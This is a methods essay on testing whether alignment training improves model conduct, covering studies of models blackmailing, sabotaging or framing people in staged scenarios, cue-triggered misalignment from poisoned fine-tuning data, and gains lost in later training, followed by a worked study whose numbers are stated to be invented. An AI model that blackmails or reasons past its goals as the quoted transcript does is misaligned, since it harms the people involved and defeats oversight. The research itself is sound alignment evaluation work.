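In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would improve a model's behavior in situations unlike the training prompts. To test this, they put a model in charge of a task and gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of runs on average.

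Researchers first had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. For another dataset, they generated the answers under a system prompt describing an assistant that thinks carefully about its role and opposes deception, then removed that prompt before training. The assistant still resisted, but now explained its ethical reasons.

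In a third dataset, called "difficult advice", users described their own dilemmas and asked what to do. The assistant itself faced no temptations. In one example, the security architect of a power grid wonders whether to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude drafted an answer, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrote it after being given the relevant part of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave).

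| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Resisting similar temptations, 30 million tokens | 15 |
| Resisting them and giving reasons, about 30 million tokens | about 3 |
| Resisting them and giving reasons, about 85 million tokens | about 1 |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewriting | 19 |
| Difficult advice, rewritten, 3 million tokens | about 1 |

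The last two rows are in effect an ablation of the correction data, and they show that nearly all of the gain came from the corrections. Sonnet 4 was the student and also wrote the corrected answers, so the gain cannot have come from a stronger teacher. The constitution guided the corrections, as the written principles did in Constitutional AI.

Training on the advice data also gave the best results on a broader automated audit, where training on temptations like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, although the two models differ in many other ways.

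Stating a reason in training answers can help even when the model has not gained moral understanding. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on 150 maths problems with boxed final answers, then counted boxed answers to questions about gifts, food and other topics. The model boxed 10 percent of these answers after training on the examples alone, and 94.5 percent when each training answer began with "I always put my final answer in" a box. But an opening sentence that never mentioned boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised the figure to 62.5 percent, and the researchers cannot explain why. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, with the lowest figure at 21.5 percent. Before crediting an improvement to reasons, a study therefore needs to compare them with irrelevant sentences in the same place.

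Good conduct can also spread to new situations when the model has no written reasons to imitate. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The model scored better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a baseline with the same amount of training. When the trait data covered only health conversations, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking, an improvement that medical knowledge cannot explain.

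### Pressure over several turns

A student may answer well at first but give way when the user persists. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no requirement but a later one did. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models from several developers gave a smaller share of safe answers as simulated users kept pushing. The share sometimes fell even when the pressure did not increase. These figures depend partly on Llama Guard 4, a later version of the classifier that had labelled single letters unsafe.

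Ability also affects results in multi-turn tests. *EUDAIMONIA* cites a finding that models' performance on ordinary tasks drops by 39 percent on average when the instructions arrive over several turns. A student that recommends broth in the eighth turn may have yielded to the parent or lost track of the baby's age. An evaluator can check whether it lost track by running a harmless conversation of the same length and asking the student for the baby's age at the end.

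Tests can combine persistence with other kinds of pressure. The 904 scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character* also use conflicting instructions and simulated tools. Chen and colleagues trained students without a stronger teacher, and those students improved on a held-out benchmark and in multi-turn audits, which makes it less likely that the training produced only a narrow fix.

### Prompts that resemble the harmful data

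When a study includes harmful training data, as Epifano's did, prompts that resemble those data may be the most revealing. Dubiński and colleagues call bad behaviour conditional misalignment if it appears only when the prompt contains a cue resembling the training data. They tested common repairs for emergent misalignment by asking the usual eight open questions with and without such a cue.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But when a user said they were bored "on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

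| Model and training data | Cue | Misaligned without the cue (%) | Misaligned with the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% ordinary recipes | Fishing or the sea | 0 | 1.4–8.7 on three of the questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
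| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat answers | Answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Classroom material | Near 0 | 7.1 |

The cues alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4.1 models that trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the classroom cue.

Repair after the harmful training worked far better than mixing in good data during it. Only about ten of the 2,400 answers in that arm (0.41 percent) were still misaligned. Epifano's repaired students may have kept a similarly small amount of misalignment. Their misalignment rate came within two points of the original model's, but their medical answers still scored about ten points lower. Lost knowledge could also explain that gap. Asking the 56 open questions with medical details added would help distinguish the two explanations.

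Inoculation prompting also left conditional misalignment. GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers under a prompt that asked for them. When it was tested under the same prompt, 21.6 percent of its answers to the open questions were misaligned if Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In further tests on two other models, conditional misalignment was higher when the student's loss on the training answers had been higher before training. In some experiments, even prompts with the opposite meaning brought the bad behaviour back, so an outsider would struggle to guess which prompts trigger it. An evaluator who has the training data can at least build test prompts from its topics, formats and system prompts.

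The equivalent fault in ordinary correction training, which involves no hidden harmful answers, would be good conduct that depends on a cue, as boxing depended on maths. For example, a student might warn users about dangers only when the prompt looks like a health question. The bleach-and-ammonia question tests for this.

### Further ordinary training

Developers often train a model further after alignment training, so an alignment gain has to last through that too. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on the Claude Opus answers about impermanence from Li, Wichers and colleagues' project. Mixing Qwen's own everyday answers into the Opus data restored its science accuracy and kept misconduct low. Training on the everyday answers afterwards also restored accuracy, but misconduct returned to 41 percent.

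Ability and conduct can evidently vary separately. The untrained student and the one trained on the mixture were about equally good at science, but their rates of misconduct differed tenfold. The student trained on the Opus answers alone misbehaved about as rarely as the one trained on the mixture, but scored 20 points lower in science. In a single run that updated all the weights, training on the mixture again raised GPQA accuracy, from 50.5 to 65.2 percent, and misconduct stayed below 5 percent.

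The result from the student that later trained on its own answers would be misleading by itself, because the student's ability and misconduct returned together. Training on its own earlier style may have pulled the student back towards its original state in both respects. Only the mixture shows that ability and misconduct can change separately. However, De la Fuente and Conmy did not test reasoning on prompts like the staged scenarios, so the student could still have reasoned worse in the situations where its conduct improved.

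They also gave further training to two finished models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released. With $m$ for the rate of misconduct, the share of the alignment gain that later training removes is

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{m_{\text{later}} - m_{\text{trained}}}{m_{\text{untrained}} - m_{\text{trained}}}$$

If alignment training lowers misconduct from 45 to 5 percent and later training brings it back to 25 percent, half the gain is lost. The model trained only with SFT on the Opus answers lost up to 88 percent of its gain, while the one that had first trained on documents explaining the philosophy lost up to 39 percent. GPQA accuracy rose during the same training, so an evaluator who tracked only ability would have seen an improvement. Each figure comes from a single run, and results also vary between test sessions. In one comparison, a gap of 8.3 points between two arms shrank to 0.2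 when the researchers tested both in the same session.

Whether alignment gains last depends on the kind of later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that better-aligned versions of a smaller Claude model kept their lead through reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a harder test. Researchers trained models similar to o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents about AIs behaving well, on the same number about AIs behaving badly, or on neither. All three then went through reasoning training without safety training. A difference remained on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but the three did not differ significantly when acting as agents. Their general capabilities were also about equal.

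Jagadeesh and colleagues reported more durable results. Training that encouraged bad medical advice did much less damage outside medicine to their model than to a comparison model. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so reinforcement learning in general, rather than its focus on good traits, may have protected their model.

A gain that fades could still have been a change in values, since training can weaken values as well as skills. Testing knowledge and conduct together after the later training is more informative. If the student still knows the three-month rule but has stopped sending parents to a doctor, then knowing the rule was not enough to produce the good conduct, although it may have been necessary.

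### Learned values or a skill in moral reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the difficult advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. That could mean the student learned to give ethical considerations more weight, or became better at working through dilemmas.

Their sample transcripts support the view that the training changed what the model gives weight to. In a typical case, a model that chose blackmail had already written that using an employee's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but it called this an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because its goal was at stake. Failure to recognize the moral problem therefore doesn't explain its choice. Sonnet 4 could also write the corrected answers itself when it had the constitution in its context. Before the new training, it misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude,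 which fits values tied to a particular character better than a skill in moral reasoning that should work under any name.

Skill is also a reasonable explanation. After training on the advice data, the model listed five options, checked whether the people shutting it down had the authority to do so, and concluded that it should comply. This is a procedure, and Ren, Wang and colleagues found that procedures learned from an arithmetic game carried over to science. A model might behave better because it now examines its options, even if it gives weight to the same things as before.

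In Li, Wichers and colleagues' comparison of written rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20 percent of cases when it learned the rules without explanations. Explaining the values behind the rules cut this to 2 percent, and adding more detailed rules cut it to 12 percent. The result fits both readings, because the explanations may have made the model more willing to follow the rules or better at understanding them.

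Another possible cause is that the model recognises it is being tested. OpenAI raises this concern about alignment documents in general. Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have memorised it, but it might still have recognised that the situation was staged.

Because Sonnet 4 wrote its own corrections, elicitation is a better explanation than imported skill. It is harder to tell whether the training elicited values or a habit of careful reasoning. The two overlap, since asking whether an action is right is part of having good values, but they predict different results. An evaluator could have the student act without first writing out its reasons, which should weaken a gain that depends on deliberation. The evaluator could also have the student judge dilemmas facing someone else, before and after training, and compare its own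 conduct only in dilemmas it judged correctly both times. A control student could train on equally careful advice about choices with no moral content, such as which of two suppliers to use. If its misconduct fell just as far, practice in weighing options could explain the gain.

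## A worked study, from design to verdict

A student model that gives bad medical advice may lack the facts, or it may have them and still fail to warn anyone. A team can find out which fault the corrections repaired by correcting the same drafts in several ways and training a separate student on each version. The study in this example and all its numbers are invented, but a small team could run such a study on an open model with about 8 billion parameters.

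The student answers 5,000 questions from patients. The team keeps 2,000 drafts that contain at least one wrong fact and at least one lapse in conduct, such as false certainty or a missing warning. A teacher then rewrites each draft in four ways. For the parent of the feverish six-week-old, the versions might be:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Draft | Fever in babies is only dangerous above 40 °C. Offer her milk often and keep the room cool. |
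| Paraphrase | A baby's fever only becomes dangerous past 40 °C. Feed her often and don't let the room get hot. |
| Facts only | In a baby under three months, fever is dangerous above 38 °C. Offer her milk often and keep the room cool. |
| Conduct only | I think fever in babies is only dangerous above 40 °C, but I may be wrong. Please have a doctor see her now. |
| Both | In a baby under three months, fever is dangerous above 38 °C. Please have a doctor see her now. |

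Two teachers, a copy of the student and a much stronger model, each write all four versions. This gives a factorial design with eight arms, one for each combination of facts (corrected or not), conduct (corrected or not) and teacher (equal or stronger). One more student trains on value-free data, to measure how much further training of any kind changes the scores.

The copy works without reference material, so the true facts in its corrections are ones the student could already produce under some prompt. If training on those corrections makes the student more accurate, it has elicited knowledge the student already had. Any further gain in accuracy from the stronger teacher's corrections is probably imported.

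Training on thousands of facts-only answers could teach the student to recognise a danger and do nothing about it. In the table, for example, the facts-only answer calls the fever dangerous and then recommends milk. The team can reduce this risk by choosing drafts that omit a warning over drafts that argue against one. It should also check whether the facts-only students warn less often than the paraphrase students.

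### Checking that each edit stayed within its type

Telling the teacher to preserve every claim doesn't guarantee that it will. Epifano's paraphrases were supposed to keep every wrong claim, and a judge model scored them about as bad as the originals (82.9 and 81.6 out of 100). But Epifano read some of them and found that "often considered harmless" had become "completely safe". A score for the whole answer can miss a change like that, so the team has to compare the versions claim by claim.

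Becker and colleagues split answers into claims and separated those that require factual knowledge from opinions, context and general reasoning. A model unrelated to either teacher can do the same here, and can also list every warning, referral, refusal and admission of doubt. A facts-only edit should leave the items on that list unchanged, a conduct-only edit should leave the factual claims unchanged, and a paraphrase should change neither. Some edits will still mix facts and conduct. For example, "Have a doctor see her now" is a referral, but it also implies that the fever is urgent, which is a factual claim. The team could decide in advance to count only stated claims as facts.

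The lists give each dataset two scores, one for accuracy and one for conduct. Each kind of edit should raise its own score and leave the other unchanged. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports similar checks from an experiment on personalised AI advice with 240 participants. Personalising the context raised participants' ratings of context by 2.18 points on a seven-point scale and did not change their ratings of style. Personalising the style raised the style ratings by only 0.51 points and may have lowered the context ratings by 0.35. The two treatments therefore differed greatly in strength, at least on these scales. Corrections can differ in the same way. If the facts-only edits fix nine in ten wrong facts and the conduct-only edits fix half the lapses in conduct, a larger effect from the facts-only edits may reflect only more thorough editing.

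The quiz that Becker and colleagues gave their student also shows which corrected facts were new to the student. If the student already knew 85 percent of the facts from its copy and 30 percent of those from the stronger teacher, the two facts-only arms differ as the design requires.

### What to hold constant and what to measure

All eight arms use the same prompts and drafts. The team also matches:

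- the length of each answer, to within 10 percent of the draft
- the total number of answer tokens, to within a few percent
- the number of training steps, the batch size and the learning rate

The length limit matters most for the conduct edits, because warnings add text and the teacher has to cut something less important to make room. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched lengths more tightly, keeping each safe text within two words of its harmful counterpart. It also helps to say which tokens were matched. In Epifano's repair experiment, the three datasets had between 113,000 and 130,000 answer tokens each, but the generic chat dataset had such long prompts that students trained on it processed about three times as many tokens in total. Using identical prompts removes that difference.

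The number of edited tokens will still differ between arms, so the team should also report the student's average loss on each dataset before training.

After training, every student takes the same tests. A neutral quiz checks whether it knows the fact each health prompt requires. The team measures its propensity to warn only on prompts whose fact every student knew both before and after training. The team also counts correct warnings across all the health prompts, then repeats the quiz and the propensity test on household dangers that no correction mentioned, such as mixing cleaning products. Two judges unrelated to the teachers and the student score the written answers.

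### The effects of facts, conduct and teacher

The invented results, averaged over seeds, are:

| Teacher | What the teacher corrected | Has the fact (%) | Warns when it has the fact (%) | Correct warnings overall (%) | Warns about household dangers it knows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Nothing (paraphrase) | 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Equal | Facts | 60 | 40 | 24 | 30 |
| Equal | Conduct | 50 | 80 | 40 | 55 |
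| Equal | Both | 60 | 80 | 48 | 55 |
| Stronger | Nothing (paraphrase) | 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Stronger | Facts | 80 | 40 | 32 | 30 |
| Stronger | Conduct | 50 | 80 | 40 | 55 |
| Stronger | Both | 80 | 80 | 64 | 55 |

Accuracy on the household quiz is 70 percent in every arm. The overall rate of correct warnings is the product of the two columns before it. Multiplying them assumes that students warn about newly learned facts as readily as about old ones, which a real study would have to test.

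For each of the three factors, four pairs of arms differ only in that factor. For example, correcting the facts under the equal teacher raises the rate of correct warnings from 20 to 24 percent without conduct edits and from 40 to 48 percent with them.

| Factor | Equal teacher, or no fact edits (points) | Stronger teacher, or fact edits (points) | Average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts (equal, then stronger teacher) | 4 and 8 | 12 and 24 | 12 |
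| Correcting conduct (equal, then stronger teacher) | 20 and 24 | 20 and 32 | 24 |
| Using the stronger teacher (without, then with fact edits) | 0 and 0 | 8 and 16 | 6 |

The stronger teacher adds 8 or 16 points when it corrects facts and makes no difference otherwise, so its average gain of 6 points matches none of the four comparisons.

An interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect depends on another. For facts and conduct it is

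$$I = (y_{\text{both}} - y_{\text{conduct}}) - (y_{\text{facts}} - y_{\text{paraphrase}})$$

where $y$ is the rate of correct warnings in an arm. Under the stronger teacher $I = (64-40)-(32-20) = 12$ points, and under the equal teacher it is $(48-40)-(24-20) = 4$.

### Why percentage shares mislead

The share of the stronger teacher's full gain, from 20 to 64 percent, that counts as alignment depends on the order in which the edits are added. Added to the paraphrase alone, conduct edits contribute 20 of the 44 points, or 45 percent. Added after the fact edits, they contribute 32 points, or 73 percent. Both calculations are correct. They differ by the 12 points of interaction, which belong to neither kind of edit alone. Averaging the two orders gives 59 percent, but only by assigning half of those 12 points to each kind of edit.

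Liu and colleagues found a much larger interaction in prompts. They gave a Gemini model documents containing risky financial advice and then asked it unrelated questions. None of its answers were misaligned when it only had the documents to consult, but 68 percent were when they also instructed it to continue in the documents' style. Tests with other texts showed that harmful content was necessary too. Someone who added the documents and the instruction one at a time would credit the entire effect to whichever they added second.

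In the invented study, a correct warning requires both knowledge of the fact and a propensity to warn, so the two rates multiply. Conduct edits double the rate of correct warnings, from 20 to 40 percent without the fact edits and from 32 to 64 percent with them. The interaction therefore does not mean that the two kinds of edit reinforced each other. If the arm with both edits had reached 72 percent, its propensity to warn would have been 90 percent instead of 80, which would have been evidence of reinforcement.

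Reporting the two rates separately is clearer. Conduct edits raised propensity by 40 points. Fact edits raised the share of prompts for which the student had the fact, by 10 points under the equal teacher and by 30 under the stronger one.

### Intervals from three seeds and from eight

A training run with another random seed gives a somewhat different student. The team runs each seed in all eight arms, calculates every effect within the seed, and treats the results as its data. Suppose that three seeds give interactions of 18, 12 and 6 points under the stronger teacher. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 6, so the 95 percent interval is

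$$12 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{6}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 12 \pm 14.9$$

The confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −3 to 27 points, so we can't conclude from three seeds that there is any interaction. Eight seeds with the same mean and spread would give an interval from 7 to 17.

If the arms vary independently and by the same amount, the average interaction between two factors has twice the standard error of one factor's average effect over all eight arms. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect therefore takes four times as many seeds.

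Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in that study. A longer test would not solve this, because more test questions reduce the noise from the questions but not the variation between runs (Knopov and Shvai, 2026, *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*).

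Knopov and Shvai also found that matching runs by seed doesn't always narrow the interval. In two comparisons of small image classifiers, runs with the same seed tended to deviate in opposite directions, though ten pairs were too few to be sure. The team should therefore choose the paired analysis and the few comparisons that will decide the verdict before it sees the results.

Each seed should vary every random step that the conclusion is meant to cover. If all eight seeds reuse one set of corrections, the intervals omit the variation in quality between one set of the teacher's corrections and another. Generating new corrections for each seed fixes this. At half an hour each, the 64 training runs would take 32 hours on one GPU.

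### Showing that two teachers make no difference

The claim that conduct edits work without a stronger teacher depends on the two conduct-only arms having the same propensity. Suppose three seeds give differences of +3, 0 and −3 points between the stronger and the equal teacher. The average difference is zero, but that doesn't establish that the teachers are equally good. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that a test may fail to find a difference because it had too little data.

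An equivalence test starts from a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The team declares the arms equivalent only if the 90 percent interval for their difference lies wholly inside the margin. (The level is 90 percent because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5 percent error rate.)

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data, and they need a practical reason for its size. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. Epifano's margins are proportionally larger, at half of a reference effect. In the invented study, the team would pay for the stronger teacher only if propensity rose by at least 4 points, so its margin is 4.

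| Seeds | 95% interval (points) | 90% interval (points) | Inside the 4-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±7.5 | ±5.1 | No |
| 5 | ±3.7 | ±2.9 | Yes |
| 8 | ±2.5 | ±2.0 | Yes |

The table assumes that the average stays at zero and the standard deviation at 3. A real average will usually miss zero, so five seeds might not be enough. Adapted to paired seeds, Knopov and Shvai's formula for the number needed is

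$$n \ge \frac{s_d^2\,(z_{0.95}+z_{0.90})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{9 \times (1.645+1.282)^2}{16} \approx 4.8$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, $\delta$ is the margin, and the two $z$ values are points on the normal curve. They give an 80 percent chance of declaring equivalence when the teachers are truly equal. Replacing the normal curve with the t distribution, as small samples require, raises the answer from five seeds to seven. A true difference of 1 or 2 points would raise it further.

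Whether two or three runs can reach this standard depends on how much the results vary between seeds. Knopov and Shvai twice compared two ways of training the image classifiers, and both times they certified equivalence with ten matched pairs. Only 3 to 7 percent of the possible selections of three pairs would have been enough. For a language model whose accuracy varied much less between runs, 67 percent of selections of three pairs out of 25 were enough. Knopov and Shvai also tried choosing the number of runs from a pilot with five runs per method. The resulting number was usually too low, and the full experiment certified equivalence 60 to 66 percent of the time instead of the intended 80. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised this to 78 to 80 percent but required about one and a half times as many runs.

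A real difference can also be too small to matter. In Epifano's repair experiment, one judge scored the corrections arm 0.6 points higher than the arm with correct answers to other prompts, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.0 and an equivalence margin of 4.7. Under Epifano's rules, this counted as a difference. By Lakens's criteria, the two arms are statistically different because the interval excludes zero, and also equivalent because it lies within the margin.

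### From results to permitted conclusions

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should match each claim to the kind of evidence behind it. A training experiment with controlled arms can show which part of the data changed the student's behavior, but not what changed inside the student or whether it cares about patients.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
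|---|---|
| Conduct edits raise propensity on health and household prompts, and the two teachers are equivalent | An alignment gain that does not need a stronger teacher |
| Conduct edits raise propensity on health prompts only | Better conduct on prompts like the training data |
| Conduct edits raise propensity more under the stronger teacher | An alignment gain that depends partly on the teacher's example, habits or writing |
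| Fact edits raise knowledge and correct warnings equally under both teachers, with propensity equivalent | Elicited knowledge |
| Fact edits raise them more under the stronger teacher, mostly through facts the student did not know, with propensity equivalent | Imported capability |
| Correct warnings rise only when the teacher corrects both | The gain needs both; no percentage shares |
| Paraphrases, or value-free data, raise the scores as much as the corrections do | No credit for the content of the corrections |
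| An interval includes zero and also extends beyond the margin | Cannot be told; run more seeds |
| Conduct edits also changed facts, or fact edits changed conduct | Cannot be told; repair the data and retrain |
| Too few prompts remain whose fact every student knew | Propensity cannot be told; write more prompts |

If the eight-seed intervals support the invented averages, the first and fifth rows both apply. In that case, the conduct edits produced an alignment gain that an equal teacher could supply, and the stronger teacher's fact edits imported medical knowledge. The smaller rise in knowledge under the equal teacher came from drawing out what the student already knew. These conclusions cover only one student and one pair of teachers, so a claim about stronger teachers in general would need several more pairs.

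### Judging a published paper without the models

A reader can work out what a null result rules out from the paper alone. Epifano's estimate for the effect of deleting a quarter of the bad rows is −1.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from −5.4 to 2.0 over three seeds. Half the interval's width is 3.7 points, and dividing that by 4.30, the t critical value for three seeds, gives a standard error of 0.86 points. The 90 percent interval uses 2.92 instead and runs from −4.2 to 0.8.

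The result therefore excludes changes of more than 4.2 points in either direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such a figure an exclusion bound, not a finding of equivalence, because it comes from the data and not from a margin fixed beforehand. A reader who had already decided that only changes of at least 5 points matter could conclude that deletion made no important difference. Under Epifano's margin for this comparison, 1.85 points, the result does not settle whether it did.

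The same work estimates the smallest effect that a study would detect 80 percent of the time as 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.4 points here. That multiplier assumes many observations. With three seeds, the smallest detectable effect is about 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction of 3 points.

Rates from different papers are hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Comparing arms within one paper that share a judge is safer. If the paper or its appendix prints some drafts and corrections, the reader can also mark each edit as fact, conduct or neither, which roughly shows what the student could have learned.

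| What the paper reports | The most it can support |
|---|---|
| Safety scores before and after training on a stronger teacher's corrections | The score rose; the cause cannot be told |
| The same, with written knowledge tests whose intervals exclude a large change | A large gain in the tested knowledge is unlikely to be the cause |
| An arm trained on corrections by an equal teacher or by the student itself | A gain as large as that arm's is possible without a stronger teacher |
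| Propensity on new topics, counted only where the student had the knowledge before and after | An alignment gain, possibly one that came from the teacher's habits |
| Separate arms for fact edits and conduct edits, with checks on the edits | Which kind of edit produced the gain |
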